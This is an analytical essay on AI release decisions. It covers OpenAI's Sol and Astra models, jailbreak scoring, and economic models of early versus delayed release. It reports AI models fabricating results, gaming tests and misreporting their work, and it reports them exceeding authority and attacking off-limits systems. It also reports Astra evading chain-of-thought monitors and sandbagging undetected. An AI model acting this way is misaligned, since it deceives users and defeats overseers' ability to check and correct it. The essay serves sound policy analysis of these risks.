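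The system card confirms that Sol took more unrequested actions than GPT-5.5, but it does not establish that Sol fabricated more results. OpenAI reports that it saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. For example, Sol changed a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew that it had not. But OpenAI gives no rate for such fabrications and no comparison with GPT-5.5. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but those were ordinary chats, so they provide little evidence about long coding tasks.

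OpenAI released Sol because the misbehaviour was still rare in absolute terms, and it advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks. It also judged that Sol fell short of Critical capability, since Sol could find security holes and parts of an attack but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target.

A model with these flaws can still pass OpenAI's framework. The framework lists five arguments that a model will not cause severe harm on its own: it lacks the ability, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems oversee it reliably, or its software environment prevents the harm. Lying to a user counts as evidence against the claim that the model follows instructions. But OpenAI can use any one or more of the five arguments for each route to severe harm, so it can rely on oversight or limited ability instead.

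Sol's cheating also made its ability hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. But the case shows how a flaw in behaviour can weaken a limit that depends on measuring capability.

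### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the first model it had classed as Critical for cyberattacks. In its 2025 framework, the company had said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework first. It was rewriting the framework in August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the added safeguards and concludes that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same wording OpenAI uses for High models. The company still gave no figure for an acceptable risk.

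OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over Sol in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

| Behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a veto by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks, with the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

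In simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra also received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for misbehaviour at level 3 or above. But Sol was a weak baseline because it had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same kind of test. OpenAI does not compare Astra with GPT-5.5 here, so the result does not establish that Astra oversteps less than GPT-5.5.

Astra's known flaw was that it was harder for OpenAI to monitor. The company relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

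After testing Sol, METR worried that later models would hide misbehaviour better and warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour might make it more concerned, according to The Decoder. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about Astra and calls a model that misbehaves less but hides its actions better "exactly the scary combination".

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the launch irresponsible. It cited Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before release. Apollo found that Astra was often aware of being tested, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents, was not encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehaviour fall to about zero, because he thought OpenAI might have suppressed particular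 problems without fixing their causes.

OpenAI can partly answer Greenblatt. It built several of the tests, including those on the automated reviewer and on warnings, after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned those exact situations. This is evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases, but it does not answer Apollo, because a model can recognise a new test as a test. In an update six days after the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that finding no failures in these tests does not show that Astra will be reliable elsewhere.

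OpenAI also pointed out that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when testers told it to. The company added automatic monitoring wherever outside customers let Astra use software tools, but it describes the model's alignment as the main protection. The release therefore depends mainly on the alignment tests, which Apollo's finding puts in doubt.

At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would not accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would stop scaling up its models until it had regained enough confidence. Transformer objected that nobody knows what that level is. Without a number or named test, outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it or whether a later model has crossed it.

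### GPT-6.1 Astra, and the trade-off with laziness

On 28 September, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reported that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. It could also continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

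Jain did not give failure rates in her statement, so it is unclear how far below the bar the model fell. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she says the company has to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. By laziness she means giving up early or taking a shortcut. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

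The trade-off exists because both behaviours depend on persistence. If a model cannot open a file, it can stop and report the problem, try another permitted route, or find someone else's password. Training that rewards it for finishing the job discourages stopping, but may also encourage it to find the password. OpenAI suspected that Sol overstepped partly because it was more persistent than GPT-5.5, and found that instructions to keep going could make the problem worse.

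But the trade-off can change. In OpenAI's office tests, showing Sol the rules on when to ask for approval cut its unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% even without those rules, so better training can reduce them too. However, OpenAI also counts needless requests for confirmation as misbehaviour.

In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to people's intent its foundation. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI therefore does not require full compliance with the Model Spec before release, and it has not said how large a shortfall it accepts.

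### Does one rule explain all three decisions?

| Model | Compared with | What improved | What got worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Reporting of completed work in ordinary chats | Unrequested actions in coding tasks | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Respect for restrictions; honesty about work | Ability to monitor the model | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Persistence | Staying within authority; honesty about work | Withheld |

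A rule that each model must behave better than the last would have blocked Sol's release, at least for coding. The rule is consistent with the other two decisions only if the loss of monitoring in Astra does not count as worse behavior.

The limit on severe harm fits better, provided OpenAI tolerates less overstepping as models become more capable. When Sol exceeded its instructions, it might delete someone's work, but it was unlikely to cause a disaster because it could not complete a serious attack alone. Astra could complete one, and OpenAI named unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of two routes from Astra to severe harm, along with malicious users. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had similar hacking skills and was more likely to exceed its authority, so the flaw OpenAI had accepted in Sol was now more dangerous. Tolerating less overstepping from more capable models is a reasonable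 rule, though Jain did not explain the decision that way.

OpenAI may also simply have become stricter. In July, after Sol's release, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training and introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. OpenAI made only the Sol decision before this happened.

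These two explanations imply different decisions about a weak model that oversteps more than its predecessor. OpenAI should be willing to release that model if it is concerned about the combination of overstepping and capability, but not if it no longer accepts any decline in alignment. The company could show which explanation is right by publishing which failure rates would block a release and whether those rates vary with capability.

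Weighing benefits against harms can also explain all three decisions, but only because it can justify almost any decision after the fact. Still, it may help explain why withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was relatively easy. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Withholding Sol or GPT-6 Astra would have been a much greater loss for them and for OpenAI.

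### Scoring a jailbreak

Deciding whether a jailbreak is acceptable is a narrower problem, and here developers have proposed something more specific. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it needs a way to tell which ones matter. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a shared way to score them after the dispute over Fable 5. Its proposal in *Redeploying Fable 5* has four criteria:

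1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth:** how many distinct kinds of attack or target the same technique works for.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Suppose a security researcher gets a model to write working attacks on one brand of office router. Weaker models can find the router's flaws but cannot exploit them. The technique fails on all other equipment, takes an expert about 40 attempts, and is known only to the researcher and the developer. On an invented scale from 1 to 5, the technique might score 4 for capability gain and 1 for each of the other criteria. That seems to call for a fix but not an emergency response.

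A week later, someone publishes a program that makes the 40 attempts automatically. Ease and discoverability both rise to 5, although neither the model nor the technique has changed. A developer that scored the jailbreak only once and filed it as minor would now be badly underestimating it.

In the example, the average score rises from 1.75 to 3.75, but Anthropic does not say whether to average the scores or act on the highest one, and it sets no score above which a developer must withdraw the model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

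None of the four criteria directly measures how much damage an attack would do. A narrow jailbreak gets a low score for breadth whether the router is used in 50 offices or 50 million. Capability gain is also a form of marginal risk, so the same jailbreak will score lower each year as weaker models improve. Anthropic expects the framework to change and says any scoring method will be imperfect. The criteria still seem useful for deciding what to fix first, which is easier than deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

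### Standards that move with competitors

A developer may also change its standard because of what others do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

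The argument for this clause is that if attackers can use another model, strict safeguards on one model do little to stop them but still block some legitimate security work by the company's customers.

This argument is persuasive only if the competitor's model is an equally good substitute and will remain available. If the model is less capable, or its developer later adds safeguards, lowering the standard does add risk. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to raise its safeguards again when the competitor improves its own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased, and has a commercial reason to conclude that it hasn't.

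The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work if every company followed it, since none could lower its standards below those of the least careful competitor. But it lets that competitor determine how far the others may lower their standards. Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions when the clause isn't used, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI is required to announce a change only when it formally adjusts its standard.

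Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No company has a significant lead in a tight race, so this condition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's clause, which requires a competitor to have already released a dangerous model. Anthropic's policy still allows a pause, and the company paused its releases of new advanced models in November.

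### Can developers mark their own tests?

Many of these weaknesses arise because the developer writes the standard, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and profits from a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for withholding the model but argued that a private company should not be responsible for this decision at all. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party.

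Developers and their defenders have answered the critics in several ways. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that companies should manage any safety risks themselves. OpenAI has objected to long-term government control over early access, saying it keeps useful tools from customers and people defending computer systems. OpenAI also promises in its framework to have some models tested by outsiders when this is "available and feasible", but it decides which models need it. Anthropic's position is closer to the critics'. It has offered the US government earlier access to its models for testing, and wants strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

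OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a launch planned for October, which is some evidence that its internal standard is real. But this is one case, and without figures nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same standard to Sol.

OpenAI's best defence is that it publishes a lot of evidence against itself. It disclosed Sol's unrequested actions and Astra's evasion of monitoring in its system cards, and Transformer drew much of its criticism from the Astra card. METR praised the company for catching Sol's cheating and sharing what it found. Outsiders can use this evidence to dispute a decision, but it gives them no power to stop a release, and they depend on OpenAI continuing to publish results that make its products look bad.

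## Releasing now or waiting for a better version

A developer can hold back a flawed system until a better version is ready, even if the system passes all of the developer's tests. Waiting protects users from the flaw but also delays the system's benefits. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, how much better the next version will be, and whether releasing the first version would help or hinder development of the second.

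### A worked example

Suppose a hazard injures 1,000 people a year. Today's system would prevent 10% of these injuries, and a version due in three years would prevent 50%. If releasing today's system doesn't delay the better version, it would prevent 100 injuries a year for three years, or 300 more than waiting.

But a flawed system may cause a scandal. Suppose the government responds by banning all such systems for a year, just as the upgrade is due. The upgrade would have prevented 500 injuries that year. If p is the chance of such a ban, early release is better as long as

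300 > 500p

so it loses once the chance of a ban exceeds 60%. Strictly, p is the extra chance of a ban that early release creates, because the better version could cause a scandal too.

A 60% threshold leaves a lot of room for error, but small changes to the example can remove it.

| Change to the example | Injuries prevented by early release, before any ban | Chance of a ban above which early release loses |
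|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 60% |
| The ban lasts one month | 300 | Early release always wins |
| The ban lasts 20 years | 300 | 3% |
| The upgrade is due in two months | 17 | 3% |
| Early release brings the upgrade forward by a year | 700 | Early release always wins |
| Early release delays the upgrade by a year | −100 | Early release always loses |

Bans could plausibly vary widely in length. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than a month. David Groves, a policy researcher at RAND, warned that deaths involving driverless cars could put the technology "on ice for 20 years" if nobody had prepared the public (TTNews, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*).

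Whether to release now also depends on how long the wait would be. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 in November. When the next version is that close, an early release has little time to do any good, and even a small chance of serious trouble can outweigh that benefit. Medical devices and cars usually take much longer to replace, so waiting for the next version leaves people without the benefits for longer.

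The last two rows show that bringing the upgrade forward by a year would prevent 400 more injuries, which is more than today's system would prevent in all three years. Arguments for early release therefore often rely on the claim that using a system speeds up its improvement.

### RAND's case against waiting

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report on driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares letting consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

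The underlying model estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars, based on assumptions the user supplies. Kalra and Groves (2017) list these inputs in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*: how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly driverless cars will spread and improve, whether they will lead people to travel more, and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road. The model does not predict these inputs.

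Kalra and Groves compared the policies under 500 sets of assumptions. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In many cases the long-term difference was more than half a million lives. At best, waiting saved about as many lives, and only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which RAND thought implausible.

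RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
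| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The imperfect cars probably save few of the extra 520,000 lives. In 2020 hardly anyone owns one, and each is only slightly safer than a human driver. In a rough reconstruction, adoption and safety rise in straight lines, and 37,000 people would die each year without driverless cars, about the number in 2016. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives and late release about 400,000, which is nearly the same ratio as RAND's. Only about 7% of the lives saved by early release are saved before 2035, when the cars become nearly perfect.

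Most of the advantage of early release comes from starting adoption sooner. If nearly perfect cars went on sale in 2035 instead of 2040, and still took 30 years to spread, the reconstruction would give about 530,000 lives saved, which closes roughly a third of the gap. The rest remains because, with early release, people would already have had 15 years to start buying the cars by 2035.

This makes RAND's result hard to apply to chatbots. ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after launch, and a developer can replace the model behind an online service for everyone at once. A head start in adoption is worth much less when adoption takes months, so the case for releasing a flawed language model early has to rest mainly on the model's immediate benefits and what the developer learns from its use.

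RAND's comparison also assumes that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra told TTNews that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate this. The method she and Paddock had used a year earlier would require about 35 billion miles of driving to estimate a death rate to within 10%. A regulator that adopted the 10% policy could therefore approve a car more dangerous than a human driver, and none of RAND's three policies includes that case.

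Kalra and Groves did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they showed any advantage. Their model left out a public backlash, which Kalra thought could stop the industry and cause more deaths than anything else. She said the right time to release them was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

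### When it pays to keep the option open

Each scenario in RAND's model specifies the future in advance. Economists have studied a different problem, in which nobody yet knows whether a technology is harmful but people may find out later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the central idea in 1974, in work on whether to develop natural land. Irreversible development has a hidden drawback because it removes the chance to act on anything learned afterwards. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

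A hypothetical system would bring $100 million of benefits a year for two years, with a 20% chance that it also does $400 million of damage a year. The expected gain is 100 − (0.2 × 400), or $20 million a year, so releasing it looks worthwhile. However, nobody can withdraw the system once it is released. Immediate release is worth $40 million over the two years.

Now suppose researchers will find out within a year whether the system is harmful, even if nobody uses it. The developer can wait, then release the system only if it is safe. That gives an 80% chance of earning $100 million in the second year, an expected value of $80 million. This is twice the expected value of releasing now, even though releasing now has a positive expected value in both years and the developer is not averse to risk.

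### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favour slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but a "disaster" may reveal it to be harmful. If that happens, some sectors using it cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage is larger the more capable the new technology has become.

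Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it becomes reasonable for more sectors to adopt. In simplified notation, a sector should adopt once

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (δ − 1)N/(r − G)]

N and O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains each year by adopting the new one. On the right, μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if so, and η is the chance that a disaster leaves the sector stuck with the new technology. Their product is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

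The expression in brackets is the loss from being stuck. Its first term is the value of all the future output the sector gives up from the old technology. The second is the value of all future damage beyond what the new technology produces, where δ is damage as a multiple of output. The discount rate is r, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Dividing by r − g or r − G adds up all future years, with later years counting for less.

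In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, the expected time until it happens at 20 years, and the chance of getting stuck at 50%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%.

If no disaster has happened by year 20, the believed chance that one will happen has fallen from 20% to about 8%, so the yearly chance of getting stuck is about 0.2%. If the old technology produces 100 units, the new one produces about 113, a gain of 13. A sector where damage would equal output has an expected loss of about 11, so it should adopt, while a sector where damage would be five times output has an expected loss of about 78 and should wait. The equation implies that only about 3% of sectors should have adopted by then, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

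The model's most surprising result is that faster growth in the new technology can slow its adoption. If the technology grows at 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60 years. Damage grows along with capability, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of the effect depends heavily on the growth and discount rates. With growth at 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, the gap between them (r − G) is only 0.2%, so the equation multiplies the current yearly level of permanent damage by 500. At 2.6% growth, the multiple is about 71. When damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

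In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important one here is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

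### What changes if only use can reveal the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a harmful AI system that produces a warning only if people use it, so waiting without any use never produces one. The chance of a warning in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place.

In the earlier $100 million example, if the damage can be revealed only through use, a developer that waits a year learns nothing and makes the same gamble, worth $20 million, in the second year. The table gives the two-year value of each choice in millions of dollars.

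| How people learn whether the system is harmful | It can be withdrawn | It cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Research finds out within a year, with or without use | Release 100, wait 80 | Release 40, wait 80 |
| Only use reveals it | Release 100, wait 20 | Release 40, wait 20 |

Waiting is better than releasing now only when research can reveal the harm before the system is used and the system cannot be withdrawn after release. Acemoglu and Lensman assume both conditions, though in their model a sector is only sometimes unable to stop using the technology. Gans also assumes irreversibility in one version of his model and still gets a different answer, so the disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about how people learn about harms.

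Gans also finds that release can be right even when the system will probably do more harm than good in the first period. If b is the yearly benefit, d the yearly damage and μ the chance of damage, full release of a system that can be withdrawn is worthwhile when

(b − μd) + (1 − μ)b > 0

ignoring the discount on the second year. The first part is the expected result in year one. The second is the benefit in year two if no damage has appeared, since the developer would otherwise withdraw the system. Suppose the chance of damage in the example is 30% instead of 20%. The developer expects to lose $20 million in the first year but gain $70 million in the second. Release remains worthwhile until the chance of damage reaches 40%. (The threshold printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would put the limit at 67%, but it contains a sign error.)

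Partial release can be best when the system cannot be withdrawn. In the original example, with a 20% chance of damage, releasing the system to two-thirds of its potential users in the first year is worth about $47 million, compared with $40 million for full release and $20 million for no release. If the damage exists, the partial release has a two-thirds chance of exposing it, while a third of users remain protected. This economic argument for staged release depends on the first stage being large enough to reveal the problem. The developer would learn less from a very small stage, though it would protect more people.

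The policy dispute is narrower than it appears from the models. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues for small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may produce knowledge, and that this could justify using the technology in a few sectors first.

### Testing as a substitute for release

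Beta testing, in which a limited group tries a product before general release, may reveal harms. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through a controlled trial, called a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. In their model, this procedure produces the best outcome for society.

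They find that a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an algorithm does to others, doesn't achieve this. Developers disagree about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe what each one expects.

Legal liability can have a similar problem. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 million but might cause $100 million of damage, for which the company would be liable. The regulator thinks the chance of damage is 20%, but the company thinks it is 1%. The company expects to pay $1 million and releases the system, while the regulator expects $20 million of damage. If the company has only $30 million, it also couldn't pay for all the damage. Liability gives a company a strong reason to investigate a danger it takes seriously but much less reason to investigate one it has dismissed, whereas a mandatory trial applies in both cases.

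Gans notes that beta testing, as these economists model it, produces information without adoption, which makes it closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning than to his own. In practice, the usefulness of a trial depends on what it can find. OpenAI's replays of old conversations, for example, cannot show what people will try once a model gains new abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example of a problem that would be even harder to detect. Schools may adopt chatbots and be unable to give them up even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. A short trial could miss this because the damage might take years to appear.

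### Does early use speed up improvement?

Kalra compared driverless cars to new human drivers, who are allowed on the road with fairly low skills because they need practice. The comparison understates one advantage of software, since a lesson from one car can improve every car in the fleet. It also omits the risk that one bad update can make every car worse.

More use finds rare failures sooner. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need about six and a half weeks to do the test driving that would take Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars 12.5 years. But finding a failure speeds up improvement only if the developer records it, understands it and can fix it without breaking something else. If engineers already know of more failures than they can fix, additional users will mostly add to the backlog. Supporting an early product can also take engineers away from the next version, and in the injury example a nine-month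 delay would be enough to cancel the benefit of releasing early.

The record of driverless cars casts some doubt on RAND's view that large gains require widespread use. After roughly 100 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's deployment was tiny compared with the consumer sales in RAND's scenarios.

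Developers of language models can learn some of the same things from their own staff, as OpenAI did with the sandbox escape. Public release helps only if outside users reveal things the staff would not. They often do, as Amazon apparently did with Fable 5, but a developer can get some of that benefit by inviting a few skilled outsiders to test the model.

### Who is harmed, and who benefits

The injury example compares only total injuries, but two systems that both reduce the total by 10% can affect people very differently. One might prevent 100 injuries and cause none, while another might prevent 150 injuries to people in cars and cause 50 to cyclists. Cyclists have good reason to object to the second. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's similar argument that reducing total deaths may still be unethical if one group's safety comes at another's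 expense.

Early release can also shift risk from later users to earlier ones. Under Gans's model, it is sometimes best to release a system that will probably do harm at first. Early users then bear the expected loss, and later users benefit from what that early use reveals. This is easier to defend if the early users know about the flaw and choose to take part. But some of the people at risk have not made that choice, such as cyclists who share the road with a driverless car, or a person whose files an AI agent deletes while working for someone else.

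Defenders of early release can reply that waiting also harms people. In the injury example, 300 people who would otherwise have been safe are hurt during the three-year wait, and they did not agree to it either. No one can identify them, because there is no way to tell which injuries the system would have prevented. That makes them easier for politicians and companies to ignore, which is a good reason to count them. But their injuries don't justify ignoring the 50 cyclists, especially if the developer could first release the system on motorways, where no one cycles.

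### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose early release in the injury example also carries a small chance of an accident that injures a million people. Early release still prevents 300 injuries, but it does more harm than good on average if it raises the chance of the accident by more than 300 in a million, or 0.03%. By the rule for clean tests given earlier, ruling out a 0.03% chance per release would take 10,000 comparable releases without such an accident. No developer will have that evidence, so developers must rely on arguments about what the system can do and how well its safeguards work.

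RAND's model left out events of this kind, such as terrorists hacking driverless cars and using them as weapons. Groves told TTNews that the cars would need very strong safeguards against hacking. A driverless fleet could cause fewer ordinary crashes every year and still be a bad choice if one attack could take over all of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large, irreversible damage lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small. They also describe a 2023 model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In that model, whether to use AI depends largely on how averse people are to risk and on whether the value of extra consumption has an upper limit. If people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, even a large increase in growth may not justify a small risk of extinction. The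 calculation gives no threshold when nobody can put an upper limit on the harm, a problem the next section discusses.

But waiting helps avoid the catastrophe only if the later release is less dangerous, and a later system may be more capable and so able to do more damage. The best argument for releasing early when the stakes are high is that people may learn to control weak systems while mistakes are still survivable. This argument is strongest when the current system is too weak to cause the catastrophe. OpenAI could say that about GPT-2, but it is much harder to say about GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself rated Critical for cyberattacks.

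## Limiting the harm a flawed system can do

A developer that cannot say how often a system will fail can still limit how much the failures cost. The expected harm from a release is

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × loss per failure

For an AI agent, exposure could be the number of actions it takes. The failure rate can't exceed 1, so if the developer caps both exposure and the loss from each failure, the most harm the release can do is the product of the two caps. If either cap is missing, nobody can state a maximum in advance, though the harm won't necessarily be enormous.

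### Three caps on a shopping agent

Suppose a company offers a shopping agent to 1,000 users. Each user can have it take up to 50 actions, and the payment system rejects any action that costs more than $100. The agent can take 50,000 actions in total, so it can waste at most $5 million. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected loss is at most $50,000.

Testing alone could not guarantee this. If a test of 10,000 actions found no failures, it would put the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, and the expected loss below $1,500, but only if users behaved as the testers did. The $5 million limit holds however anyone behaves, but it requires all three caps, as removing them one at a time shows.

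| Cap removed | What could then happen | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every action wastes $100 | $5 million |
| $100 per action | Every action pays a false invoice for $10,000 | $500 million |
| 50 actions per user | Every agent gets stuck in a loop and buys something each minute for two days | $288 million |
| 1,000 users | A million people sign up | $5 billion |

The last three figures are only examples, because a larger invoice or a longer loop would cost more. The company could also cap total spending at, say, $1 million, and that cap would hold whatever happened to the other limits.

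Spending caps work only if something other than the model enforces them. Telling an agent not to spend more than $100 makes overspending less likely, but a payment system that rejects larger amounts makes it impossible. The caps also cover only direct losses, so an agent could still publish a customer's medical records without spending anything.

### When nobody can state a maximum

If a developer cannot recall a system, it cannot limit people's exposure to the system's flaws. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that was getting more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could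 stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work, and a flaw discovered in five years would affect everyone still using one.

Copies of a system also share its flaws. If the shopping agent's failures are independent, a failure rate of 1% produces about 500 failures in 50,000 actions, and more than 600 is very unlikely. If there is instead a 1% chance that a bad update makes every copy fail on every action, the expected loss is still $50,000, but there is a 1% chance of losing the full $5 million. Without a cap on the number of copies, that loss has no limit either. Boeing's 737 MAX airliners shared a software flaw. According to MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, part of a guide to AI failures, Boeing first blamed foreign pilots for the crashes, though the causes included faulty software and a lack of pilot training. A company that mistakes a shared flaw for one operator's error is likely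 to leave the other copies in use.

Attackers deliberately raise a system's failure rate. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%. Someone who tries 20 jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, has an 83% chance of finding at least one that works. OpenAI has safeguards besides the model's refusals, so the chance of a successful attack should be lower.

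Harm can also reach people who never agreed to take part. In 2014, British immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test, and a voice recognition system checked the recordings for cheating. The government did not understand how often the system made mistakes, and undertrained staff reviewed the recordings it flagged. As a result, according to MITRE, Britain cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. The government was the system's only real user, so a useful measure of exposure would have counted everyone who took the test, none of whom could switch to a better product.

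Most of the expected harm may come from failures so rare that nobody has seen one. Suppose one failure in a million costs $1 billion and the rest cost $100 each. The average loss is about $1,100, but a developer that had seen 1,000 failures would almost certainly estimate it at $100. California's AI safety law, SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could cause $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths, according to Fortune (2026).

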